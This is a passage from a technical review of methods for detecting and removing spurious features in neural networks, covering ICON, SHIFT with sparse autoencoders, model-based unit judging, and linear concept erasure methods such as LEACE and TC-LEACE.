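In a test on real images, Rane and colleagues inserted a microscope-lens artefact into 0% to 90% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-cancer dataset and trained a network on each of the ten versions. The more often the artefact appeared in melanoma pictures during training, the more the network relied on it. Balanced accuracy was 0.2 percentage points higher with the artefact than without it for the network trained at 10%, and 7.0 points higher for the one trained at 90%. On an audit set where artefact and melanoma correlated at 0.30, the share of explained variance that ICON attributed to the artefact at the output rose from about 0% to 43%.

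They then checked for false alarms by auditing the network that had never seen the artefact, using sets in which the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's share stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while a linear probe's rose to up to 12%. A similar test used a timestamp that was absent from every network's training data but correlated with the lens in the audit set. ICON's share again stayed below 1%, while that of one type of concept vector ranged from 0.5% to 11%.

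These results show that ICON avoids a common kind of false alarm. They are weaker evidence on whether it misses artefacts that a network uses, because Rane and colleagues reported the lens's share in lens-reliant networks only at a correlation of 0.30. As the mixed feature shows, at 0.94 the rule can assign an artefact a share near zero whether or not the network uses it. Auditing the lens-reliant networks at the higher correlations too would test for such misses.

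### Binge drinking and brain age

Rane and colleagues also used 30 concepts and the outcome to audit two networks trained on brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study. Nobody knew the right answer for either network in advance.

One network distinguished binge drinkers from people who never binged with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the largest share of the network's output, about 40%, to sex and almost nothing further to binge drinking itself. A linear probe also identified body mass index and past addiction. A new network trained on data where sex and binge drinking were unrelated was only 53.3% accurate.

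Arithmetic supports ICON's interpretation. Sex and binge drinking correlated at 0.23 in the original data, so guessing from sex alone would be right about 61.5% of the time, slightly more often than the network. The remaining accuracy on the balanced data, 3.3 points above chance, is harder to interpret. The standard error is 1.4 points with about 1,200 test participants, so the scans may contain a weak signal of drinking. However, the retrained network could have learned that signal even if the original network had not.

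The other network predicted people's age with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed 77% of the output's variance to age and under 1% to a few other concepts, such as the date of the scan, and left about 22% unexplained by any listed concept. The 77% partly reflects the network's accuracy (R² = 0.75), because ICON accounts for age first and assigns it all the variance it shares with the other concepts.

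To check these results, the researchers took the five concepts besides age that ICON ranked highest and the five that the probe ranked highest, eight in all. For six of the eight, they could build test sets in which the concept no longer correlated with age, and the network's error changed by no more than 0.07 years on average for any of them. They also applied Shah and Peters's residual test to see whether predictions depended on each concept once age and the other seven were known. It found such a dependence for three concepts, which were ICON's top three after age: scan date, reaction time and frequency of alcohol use.

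The match is encouraging but less exact than it looks. Systolic blood pressure narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.0065 against a cut-off of 0.00625. The probe had also ranked reaction time highly. Scan date showed by far the strongest dependence, but the researchers could not build a test set for it or for one other concept, so its effect on the network's errors remains unmeasured. The checks do count against the probe's top rankings of employment status and sex, since neither showed a significant dependence.

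### Nonlinear and missing concepts

ICON measures only linear relations. If a feature is high for both the youngest and the oldest patients and low for those in between, it may not correlate with age at all, and its variance will count as unexplained. Variance from concepts that nobody annotated will also count as unexplained, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that ICON can't separate these two sources. In the hidden layers of the skin-cancer networks, the unexplained share was about 80% or more, so a concept with 10% of the explained variance in such a layer has at most about 2% of the total.

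When a concept has no annotations, some of its variance can be credited to a correlated concept instead of the unexplained share. If the auditor of the feature z = c₁ + noise has no annotations for c₁, then c₂ gets 0.32 and the unexplained share rises only from 0.50 to 0.68. Most of c₁'s variance is credited to c₂, even though c₂ is not part of z. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend supplying every available annotation, although even a long list can leave out the concept that matters.

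### Following a concept from layer to layer

ICON's shares and the unexplained part sum to 1, so an auditor can compare the shares across layers. The lens artefact was present in the early layers of the skin-cancer networks, whether or not their training images contained it, because it was visible in the audit images. Its share disappeared over the last few layers of the network trained without it, but persisted to the output of the network trained with it on 40% of melanomas. The brain-age network similarly had scanner-related concepts in its early layers but almost none at the output.

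The network probably encodes but does not use a concept that fades before the output, and it may use one that persists. A concept's share in a hidden layer is a poor guide to whether it will persist. In one version of the artificial-image simulation, a confounder accounted for 77% of the true concept shares at the output but only 11% two layers earlier, where image content irrelevant to the prediction still dominated. A share can also grow just because the network discards other information.

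Even when concepts are unrelated, a concept that the network uses fully can explain little of the variance in its activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) trained networks to report two independent properties of a list of 0s and 1s. The easy one was the value of a single entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. Yet the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the second-to-last layer and the hard one only about 5%, according to the follow-up paper *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

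In a chest X-ray network, an obvious scanner trace could explain much of a layer's variance and a subtle sign of fluid little, even though the network's output depends mainly on the fluid. The scanner trace's share of the variance at the output is more informative than its share in the layer, but it is still a correlation, so it can't confirm that the network relies on the trace.

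## Judging features by inspecting what activates them

ICON and the independence tests can only detect concepts that someone has already annotated. Without annotations, an auditor can still look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, work out what they have in common, and decide whether that matters for the task.

### Crowd workers and ImageNet neurons

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked crowd workers to judge the neurons of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A neuron counted as "core" for a class if it responded to part of the object, and "spurious" if it responded to something that tends to appear with the object, such as the fingers in pictures of band-aids.

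They used a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, because people can more often recognise what the neurons of such networks respond to. The second-to-last layer has 2,048 neurons, too many to inspect for each class. They therefore calculated how much each neuron adds, on average, to the score of a class:

importance = average activation on images the network assigns to the class × weight from the neuron to the class

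They kept the five most important neurons for each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 class-neuron pairs. They chose not to rank neurons by their link to the network's mistakes, because a network can classify every picture correctly for a bad reason.

For each pair, workers saw the five images that most activated the neuron among those the network assigned to the class. They also saw heatmaps marking in red where the neuron responded, and copies of the images altered to activate the neuron more strongly. A second panel gave the class's name and definition, Wikipedia links and three example photographs. Workers then said whether the red region was on part of the main object, on another object or on the background, gave a reason and rated their confidence. Five workers judged each pair, and if most chose "another object" or "background", the neuron counted as spurious.

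The workers judged 160 pairs spurious and 1,000 core. At least one of the five neurons was spurious for 93 of the 232 classes. All five were spurious for space bars, miniskirts and seat belts. Spurious neurons were more common among those ranked fourth and fifth, so inspecting more neurons per class would probably reveal more of them.

The reliability of these verdicts is harder to judge. Singla and Feizi report that 205 workers completed an average of 5.66 tasks each, which makes 1,160 judgements. Five judgements per pair would make 5,800, or about 28 per worker, which is inconsistent with that total. They released the anonymised results, but their description of the study doesn't include how often workers agreed, so readers can't tell from it how many of the 160 verdicts were decided by three votes to two.

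The verdicts also depended on the wording of the question. Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then called limbs spurious for dogs, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. Singla and Feizi switched to asking whether the attribute is part of the object, which makes limbs core.

A second study tested whether a verdict based on five images also applies to other images. For each spurious neuron, Singla and Feizi ranked the class's training images by activation, took the top 65, and showed workers the first five and last five of these. For 152 of the 160 neurons (95%), most workers said that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both groups. This result supports using the heatmaps to locate the same attribute in many more images. But the study did not test whether "spurious" was the right verdict,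 and it did not include the 1,000 core neurons.

Singla and Feizi then tested how much networks rely on these features by adding noise to the regions marked by the heatmaps. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Across all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in core regions.

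### What heatmaps and majority votes hide

A heatmap shows where in an image a neuron responds, but not which property of that region it responds to. In one example, the red region covers both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and only the amplified images show that the neuron responds to the wires. Workers seem to have used these amplified images rarely. In their written reasons, the word "highlighted", which refers to the heatmaps, appears more than 1,200 times and "amplified" only 29 times, though their instructions told them to rely mainly on the heatmaps.

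Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss signals without a location, such as gender or race. In the running example, a heatmap would easily show that a neuron responds to the facility code in the corner of the film. But scanner texture covers the lungs too, so a neuron that responds to it could look like a disease feature. Singla and Feizi also rescale each heatmap from 0 to 1, so a weak response can look as red as a strong one.

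The choice of images also hides mixing. If a neuron's value is aT + bN with little noise, and both coefficients are positive, its highest values come from images that contain both the target and the nuisance factor, even if one coefficient is ten times the other. Workers also saw only images that the network had assigned to the class, so they rarely saw how a neuron responds to water without a duck. Adding images of ducks on land and of water without ducks would reveal which coefficient is larger.

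Workers who noticed that a neuron covered both the object and the background could not say so, because "both" was not an available answer. Suppose each worker has a 60% chance of choosing "main object" for such a neuron. The majority of five workers will then call it core 68% of the time and spurious 32% of the time. With 101 workers, the majority will call it core about 98% of the time. A larger panel makes the verdict more repeatable, but the verdict still doesn't show that the neuron is mixed. To detect mixed neurons, an auditor could add "both" as an answer and report how the votes split.

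Combining the answers "another object" and "background" also affects the result. If two workers choose the main object, two choose another object and one chooses the background, the neuron counts as spurious, even though "main object" tied for the most votes.

### Switching off irrelevant units in a language model

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) had people judge SAE units in language models, then tested whether acting on those judgements improved a classifier. They call the method SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming).

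They tested it on short biographies labelled by occupation and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted occupation perfectly. No test that compares people of the same occupation could separate the two, because the data had no female professors or male nurses. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of a language model and then applied SHIFT:

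1. Estimate how much each SAE unit affects the classifier. The exact effect is the change in the classifier's loss m when the unit's activation a is set to zero. Calculating this for every unit would take too long, so they approximate it from gradients. The simplest version is −a × ∂m/∂a.
2. Read each unit with a large effect. The inspector sees the texts that activate it most and the words that it makes the language model more likely to produce.
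3. Switch off the units that seem irrelevant to the task.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those units still off.

On Pythia-70M, they inspected 67 units and judged 55 irrelevant, including units that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. On Gemma-2-2B, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. They then measured accuracy on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

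| Measure | Original | Random units off | SHIFT | SHIFT with retraining | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: occupation | 61.9% | 61.8% | 88.5% | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| Pythia: gender | 87.4% | 87.5% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Pythia: worst group | 24.4% | 24.4% | 76.0% | 89.0% | 91.9% |
| Gemma: occupation | 67.7% | 67.3% | 76.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemma: gender | 81.9% | 82.3% | 51.5% | 52.4% | 50.6% |
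| Gemma: worst group | 18.2% | 18.0% | 50.0% | 92.9% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without any labelled examples that separate gender from occupation. Human judgement supplied the information that the data lacked. Choosing which units to switch off by human judgement also worked about as well as using balanced labels to choose the same number. Before retraining, the units chosen with balanced labels gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.9% on Pythia, lower than with human judgement, and 56.7% on Gemma, which was higher.

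The same procedure failed with neurons, because Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used balanced labels to pick the neurons most responsible for the gender signal, removing these neurons lowered Gemma's worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 5.6%. The neurons that mattered most for gender also helped identify the occupation, so they were mixed features.

Marks and colleagues also propose SHIFT for finding nuisance factors nobody had thought of. Their experiment is weaker evidence that an inspector would find one, because they judged the units themselves after building the correlation with gender into the data. They acknowledge that labels for units may vary between annotators and between tasks.

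SHIFT also cannot separate the concepts in a mixed unit. For example, a unit that activates on "actress" would carry both gender and occupation, and the inspector would have to keep or delete the whole unit. An SAE with too few units can produce such mixtures through feature hedging, even if the language model represents the two concepts separately.

### Is the biography task too easy?

The main objection to this experiment is that units for single words are enough to solve it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) repeated it in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, using SAEs at different places in Pythia-70M. One was the embedding, the first step, which turns each word or piece of a word into numbers before the model combines it with its neighbours. A unit there can recognise "she", but not a phrase or a topic.

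| Where they switched units off | Accuracy for occupation |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% |
| Embedding and all later layers with SAEs | 88% |
| Embedding only | 86% |
| Later layers only | 84% |

Single-word units accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies would therefore probably give a similar result without an SAE. The last row shows that units in later layers work almost as well, so this objection is more a criticism of the task as a test of SHIFT than of SHIFT itself.

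It matters because the intended uses are harder. For example, Marks and colleagues want to separate what a human overseer approves of from what is actually desirable when both predict a model's training reward equally well, and no list of words distinguishes the two. Scanner texture in X-rays is a similar problem because there is no equivalent of a pronoun to delete.

### A formatting feature that predicted "harmless"

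*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, describes a case where inspection revealed a nuisance factor that was more than a single word. In preliminary work at the AI company Anthropic, they trained classifiers on SAE units to recognise harmful requests about biological weapons, then looked at the examples that activated the units with the largest weights.

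One unit with a strong weight towards "harmless" activated on instructions for formatting academic publications, such as "use 2000 words and italics for headers", even though formatting doesn't make a request harmless. The unit was active in 10% to 15% of the examples in three artificially generated datasets, and a strong majority of those examples were harmless. The classifier had learned a real correlation in its training data, so the flaw was in the dataset.

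When Bricken and colleagues switched the unit off and retrained the classifier, performance fell on several of the artificial datasets, because they shared the correlation, but did not change on prompts written by people. An auditor who judged the unit only by its effect on the artificial test sets would have called it legitimate. Discovering the problem depended on someone looking at the unit and finding it suspicious, which was easy here because it had a large weight and a recognisable theme.

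### Replacing the inspector with a model

People can't read thousands of units, so Karvonen and colleagues automated SHIFT in their 2024 paper and used it to compare SAEs. If an SAE represents gender and occupation in separate units, switching off the gender units should repair a biased classifier. Their first test, spurious correlation removal (SCR), measures how much of the possible improvement this achieves:

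SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

By this formula, the SHIFT results above, without retraining, would score 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma.

The second test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), doesn't need two correlated labels. It trains a probe for each of several classes, such as occupations, and switches off the units most important to one probe. The score is that probe's drop in accuracy minus the average drop for the other probes. For example, if removing the "nurse" units lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 25 percentage points and each other probe's by 3 points, the score is 0.22.

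To find the relevant units, Karvonen and colleagues calculated

contribution = (unit's direction · probe's weights) × (average activation in the class − average activation outside it)

They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, the units with the largest contributions, along with five texts that activated each unit and five words that it promoted. The model rated how strongly each unit related to each concept, from 0 to 4. The automated SHIFT switched off only the units that the model judged unrelated to the target. Since a score of 1 counted as related, a unit for "actress" would probably stay on. The separate ratings can at least record that a unit relates to both concepts.

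The researchers chose which concept to treat as spurious partly for convenience. On Pythia, the biased classifier relied mostly on gender, so they removed gender. On Gemma, the classifier relied mostly on occupation, so they removed occupation and measured whether it got better at predicting gender. This is a reasonable way to test how well an SAE separates two concepts, but it doesn't test whether a judge can tell which of them is legitimate.

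*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a later version without the judge. It chooses the units with a probe trained on the nuisance labels, to avoid the cost and possible biases of a language model. Scores with and without the judge had correlated at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP, but the new version requires the labels that SHIFT was designed to do without, and it no longer checks whether anyone could recognise the units by inspecting them. In the 2024 paper, an untrained SAE had done relatively well on TPP without the judge.

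Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the version without a judge and advises against using either SCR or TPP. This is the audit in which some trained SAEs outranked a perfect one on artificial data. On the same data, SCR's correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the true features was 0.65 when the test removed 10 units, but −0.64 when it removed 500. TPP's correlation was about zero when the test removed 10 units. On a real language model, with 500 units removed, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. If the scores were accurate, this would mean that training makes an SAE worse. A high SCR or TPP score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE's units are clean enough for an auditor to judge one by one.

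### Do models and people reach the same verdicts?

Researchers now use language models to judge units in practice as well as in benchmarks. *Less is Enough* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o-mini to rate the relevance of SAE units to a task and treats any unit rated below "maybe" as irrelevant. How well such ratings match human ones depends on the question.

Models do well at describing units. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini and three people predicted whether a unit would activate on given texts, and their predictions matched 97.3% of the time. In *From Input to Output* (2026), an automated system and two people rated explanations of 40 units as pass or fail. The system agreed with one person on 95.0% of decisions and with the other on 92.5%, and the two people agreed with each other on 92.5%. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many units passed. If 90% did, two judges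 who each passed 90% of units at random would agree 82% of the time.

Models do worse when they have to decide which units to keep. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) compared the language model Qwen3-235B with three psychologists, who judged 723 candidate units as valid or not and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. The psychologists accepted 138 units and the model accepted 286, with 103 in common. The model accepted 75% of the units the psychologists accepted, but the psychologists had rejected 64% of the units the model accepted.

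Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The psychologists and the model agreed on 505 of the 723 units, or 70%, but chance would give 56%, so kappa is only 0.31. In the 2024 paper by Karvonen and colleagues, kappa between Claude and the researchers was 0.44 for whether a unit relates to gender and 0.58 for whether it relates to occupation. These values may be too high, because the researchers had adjusted the instructions after looking at cases where the ratings differed.

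| Question | Source | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Will this unit activate on this text? | *C²R* | 97.3% |
| Is this explanation of the unit plausible? | *From Input to Output* | 92.5% to 95.0% |
| Does this unit relate to gender or occupation? | Karvonen and colleagues (2024) | kappa 0.44 and 0.58 |
| Is this candidate unit valid? | *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* | 70%, kappa 0.31 |

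Auditors ask whether a unit is relevant to the task, which is closer to the last two rows than to the first two. If the model made similar mistakes in an audit, then even if it were used only to shorten the list for human inspectors, they would miss a quarter of the units they would have picked. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* keeps people involved throughout, with a psychologist who checks the model's labels and passes uncertain cases to a panel of three.

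## Removing the nuisance part of a mixed feature

An auditor using SHIFT must either keep or delete a mixed unit whole. To preserve the unit's target information, an auditor can try to remove only the nuisance part, either by erasing a direction from the layer's activations or by rewriting the activations as new, less mixed features. How much target information survives depends on how much it overlaps with the nuisance part in the layer and how well the auditor can locate the nuisance part.

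### The geometry of projection

Let t be the direction in which activations move when the target changes, and n the direction in which they move when the nuisance factor changes, each with length 1. Let c be the cosine of the angle between them. Projecting out n means subtracting from every activation vector its component along n. The target direction becomes t − cn, and its squared length is

‖t − cn‖² = 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c²

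In a two-dimensional picture, n is a horizontal arrow and t is an arrow of the same length that rises at an angle from the same point. The projection flattens the picture onto the vertical axis, so n shrinks to a point and only the height of t remains. If t is vertical, it loses nothing. In Klein's restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, or angles of 49 to 34 degrees. Projecting out food would leave 58% of the squared length of the service direction at 49 degrees and 31% at 34 degrees.

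A shorter arrow matters only because of noise. Without noise, a classifier could multiply what remains by a constant and lose nothing. Suppose the target shifts the activations by 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 in every direction. Among films with the same nuisance value, the AUC for the target is 0.96 along t. After projection it is 0.91 for c = 0.65 and 0.84 for c = 0.83. With this noise, no linear score that is unaffected by the nuisance factor can do better, because its weights must be at right angles to n. The loss can be small in practice. Letting Klein's probes remove the nuisance direction lowered AUC by at most 0.007.

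### Erasing with nuisance labels only

The auditor doesn't know n and has to estimate it from labelled films. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe for the nuisance factor, projects out the direction of the probe's weights, and repeats until a new probe does no better than guessing.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced this loop with a formula. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at the nuisance factor if and only if the average activations are the same for each of its values. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the nuisance factor. Many edits achieve it, and least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the one that changes the activations least on average:

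r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − average of x)

W rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction, P picks out the part that covaries with the nuisance factor, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a two-valued nuisance factor, LEACE removes a single direction.

The formula doesn't use the target, which causes trouble when target and nuisance are correlated. Take a layer with two neurons, T + noise and N + noise, where T and N are each +1 or −1 and have a correlation of 0.8. The ideal edit would delete the second neuron. But the layer's covariance with N is (0.8, 1), because the first neuron correlates with N through the disease. LEACE removes that direction, and the only combination of the two neurons that survives is, up to scale,

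T − 0.8N + noise

This is the opposed feature from the independence tests. It depends strongly on the scanner but doesn't correlate with it. Without noise, it equals 0.2 for effusion patients on their usual scanner and 1.8 on the unusual one. For healthy patients, it equals −0.2 on their usual scanner and −1.8 on the unusual one. The edited layer is therefore worst at diagnosing the most common kinds of film.

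Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, found the same reversal in real networks. They trained on Waterbirds with 90% of birds on their usual background. An ordinary classifier correctly classified 92% to 98% of birds on the usual background and 73% to 77% on the unusual one. After they applied LEACE and retrained the last layer, it correctly classified 61% to 79% on the usual background and 91% to 95% on the unusual one.

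### A probe's confounding carries over to the removal

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe for the nuisance factor may use target features even when the nuisance features alone predict that factor perfectly. Their argument concerns the margin, which is the distance from a classifier's boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression tends to maximise this margin if it trains for long enough.

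Suppose a layer has one feature for the scanner and one for fluid. The scanner feature is 1 or 3 on films from scanner A, depending on how strong the trace is, and −1 or −3 on films from scanner B. The four training films, written as (scanner, fluid), are (1, 1) and (3, −1) from scanner A, and (−1, −1) and (−3, 1) from scanner B. The scanner feature alone separates the scanners perfectly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both features equally has a margin of 1.41, because the two features have the same sign on the two films closest to the scanner-only boundary. Training selects the second probe although it is no more accurate.

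INLP then projects out the direction (1, 1), which turns the fluid feature into half the difference between fluid and scanner. A classifier that had used only fluid to classify all four films correctly now gets a value of 0 for both films with a faint trace. It has lost information about the target and started to depend on the scanner.

Kumar and colleagues checked this on classifiers trained on data with only one value of the nuisance factor, so they had no reason to use it. A harmless removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. In an artificial task where the nuisance was sentence length, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to 50%, which is guessing, and did so faster when target and nuisance were more strongly correlated. On natural language inference data, it reduced the classifier to guessing at every correlation above zero. Stopping early was not a safe remedy. By the time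 one classifier's accuracy began to drop in the artificial task, changing the sentence length already moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal.

LEACE trains no probe, but the covariance it uses has the same flaw, as the 0.8 in the example above shows. An auditor could fit LEACE on data resampled so that scanner and disease are unrelated. In the two-neuron example, the covariance would then be (0, 1), and LEACE would delete the correct neuron.

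### Protecting the target with its own labels

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add to LEACE the condition that the covariance between the activations and the target stay exactly the same. They call the method SPLICE, and later work calls it SPLINCE. It removes the same direction as LEACE but moves each point to a different place along that direction, which preserves the covariance with the target. This is possible unless target and nuisance covary with the activations along the same direction.

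They also proved that if someone retrains a linear classifier on the edited activations without penalizing large weights, its predictions are the same for every projection that removes the same direction. In the two-neuron example, every such projection leaves only T − 0.8N, though projections may differ in where they put it. The added condition can therefore matter only if the classifier stays fixed or its training includes a penalty.

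In language models, the last layer usually stays fixed. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tried to remove gender stereotypes about professions (a plumber is a man) while keeping facts (a waitress is a woman). The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" rise for each one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype score or factual score. A factor of 1 means no effect.

| Model | Stereotype: original, LEACE, SPLINCE | Fact: original, LEACE, SPLINCE |
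|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59, 0.85, 0.79 | 15.7, 12.1, 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84, 0.88, 0.81 | 20.2, 16.3, 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98, 0.88, 0.82 | 19.0, 7.7, 13.4 |

Both methods removed most of the stereotype effect, and SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect. However, SPLINCE made the two Llama 2 models respond more strongly to facts than they originally did, so preserving a covariance evidently does not guarantee that behaviour is preserved. The researchers also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers.

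Joint subspace estimation (JSE), from Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, looks for a different direction to remove. It fits two logistic regressions at once, one for the target and one for the nuisance factor, and requires their weights to be at right angles. It then projects out the target direction and fits both again, until no target direction is left. The nuisance direction that remains should be free of target information. JSE stores this direction, removes it from the original activations, and repeats the process to find another.

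JSE uses two statistical tests to determine when to stop. A nuisance direction must predict the nuisance factor better than always guessing the more common value would, and better than it predicts the target. INLP has no equivalent of the second test, so it can go on to remove directions that mostly carry information about the target.

The researchers compared the methods on networks trained with a 90% match between target and nuisance. They retrained the last layer after each removal and tested on data without the correlation. The table gives the accuracy for the worst group.

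| Data (target, nuisance) | No removal | INLP | LEACE | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird, background) | 72.4% | 71.8% | 61.1% | 87.8% |
| CelebA (hair colour, sex) | 55.3% | 57.4% | 59.6% | 74.4% |
| MultiNLI (contradiction, "!!" at the end) | 49.7% | 48.1% | 67.6% | 63.4% |

On Waterbirds, JSE roughly matched the 87.3% from training on balanced data without any removal. On CelebA it fell short of the 81.3% from balanced training, and on the text data LEACE did better than JSE. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had made the two concepts overlap in the text model. JSE assumes that concepts don't overlap, or at least that each has enough directions of its own, so it would be risky for concepts like service and food, whose directions are far from perpendicular.

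### Erasing only what remains at a fixed target

The trouble with LEACE in the two-neuron example has a general cause. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a nuisance factor is associated with the diagnosis, and a linear classifier can still detect the disease after an edit, then the edit cannot have hidden the nuisance factor from linear classifiers both among all patients and among patients with the same diagnosis.

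For the proof, let β be the difference in disease rates between two scanners, and suppose a linear score averages d higher in patients with the disease than in those without it. If patients with the same diagnosis have the same average score on both scanners, the scanners' overall averages still differ by βd, because one scanner has a higher proportion of sick patients. Hiding the scanner overall requires this difference to be zero, so either β or d must be zero. SPLINCE hides the scanner overall and keeps d, so it must leave a scanner difference among patients with the same diagnosis.

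He, Li and colleagues therefore developed task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which computes the covariance between activations and nuisance separately for films with and without the target, then removes both resulting directions. In the two-neuron example, both covariances point along the second neuron, so TC-LEACE deletes that neuron and leaves T + noise. The remaining signal still predicts the scanner to some extent, as any good effusion detector would.

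They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, with pneumothorax as the target and a chest tube as the attribute to hide. Pneumothorax appeared in 88% of films with a tube and 11% of those without, so β is 0.77. Suppose a linear score ranks a film with a pneumothorax above one without it 95% of the time, whether or not either film shows a tube. By their formula, overall erasure would lower this to 65% for pairs in which only the pneumothorax film has a tube. Such pairs make up 39% of the total, so the AUC would drop from 0.95 to about 0.83.

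In the experiment, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis after LEACE, even though a classifier detected them less well overall than the diagnosis alone would allow. TC-LEACE recovered most of the pneumothorax accuracy that linear classifiers had lost with LEACE. Tubes remained about as detectable within a diagnosis as with LEACE, to within a preset margin, so the measured advantage of TC-LEACE was more in accuracy than in concealment. TC-LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers and the data used to fit it.

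| Method | Labels it needs | What it guarantees on the fitting data |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | Nuisance | Nothing exact; it stops when a new probe fails |
| LEACE | Nuisance | No linear classifier can predict the nuisance |
| SPLINCE | Nuisance and target | The same, with the target's covariance unchanged |
| JSE | Nuisance and target, on the same films | Nothing exact; it assumes perpendicular directions |
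| TC-LEACE | Nuisance and target, on the same films | Equal average activations for both nuisance values at a fixed target |

TC-LEACE's goal best matches that of an auditor who wants features to be independent of the scanner among films with the same diagnosis. Like stratification, it needs enough films of every combination of diagnosis and scanner.

### Splitting the feature with a sparse autoencoder

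A mixed neuron may be the sum of several SAE units that are each less mixed. An auditor can then switch off the units that carry the nuisance factor and rebuild the activations from the rest. SAEs generally lack identifiability proofs, so such units are not guaranteed to exist.

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder on the second-to-last layer of an image network and compute how strongly each unit correlates with the presence of the nuisance factor in a small labelled set. They set the 1% of units that correlate most strongly to zero, then pass the reconstructed activations to the original classifier without retraining it. The labelled set has equal numbers of images from all four combinations of target and nuisance, so the two are uncorrelated and a unit that encodes only the target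 should not be set to zero by mistake.

One of their datasets contains skin images in which a coloured bandage appears with half of the benign tumours but only 0.5% of the malignant ones. A network can learn that a bandage means "benign". The table compares muting with the better of two methods that retrain using the same labels. It shows accuracy for the worst group, first with 25 and then with 200 labelled images per combination.

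| Data and network | Original | SAE muting | Best retraining method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.9%, 74.8% | 27.7%, 73.0% |
| Skin, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8%, 58.9% | 47.0%, 66.5% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 83.3%, 83.6% | 78.4%, 83.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2%, 50.3% | 58.4%, 72.1% |

Muting did best where labels were scarce, except with AlexNet on Waterbirds. It also worked on ResNet50 with labels for benign tumours alone, reaching 74.3%. Correlating units with bandages only among benign tumours holds the target fixed, so the usual confounding can't arise.

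The loss on the target seems small. On the skin images with ResNet50, the average accuracy of the other three groups rose from about 84% to 86%. With AlexNet on Waterbirds, it fell from about 82% to 80%, and some of that drop must come from losing the background as a cue.

It is less certain that the muted units carried only the nuisance. With ResNet50 on Waterbirds, accuracy stayed level until more than 70% of the units were muted. Ahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that the SAE separates the two kinds of feature stably. But a classifier that can do without most of its units would also stay accurate after losing many that carry the target. Muting random units for comparison, as Marks and colleagues did, would help distinguish between these explanations.

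**Penalising units.** Switching a unit off doesn't remove information that other units share. Deleting gender from a job application, for example, leaves the name "Alice". Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, therefore subtract the unwanted units and also add a penalty while training a new linear classifier:

loss = prediction error + λ Σ |θ · wⱼ|

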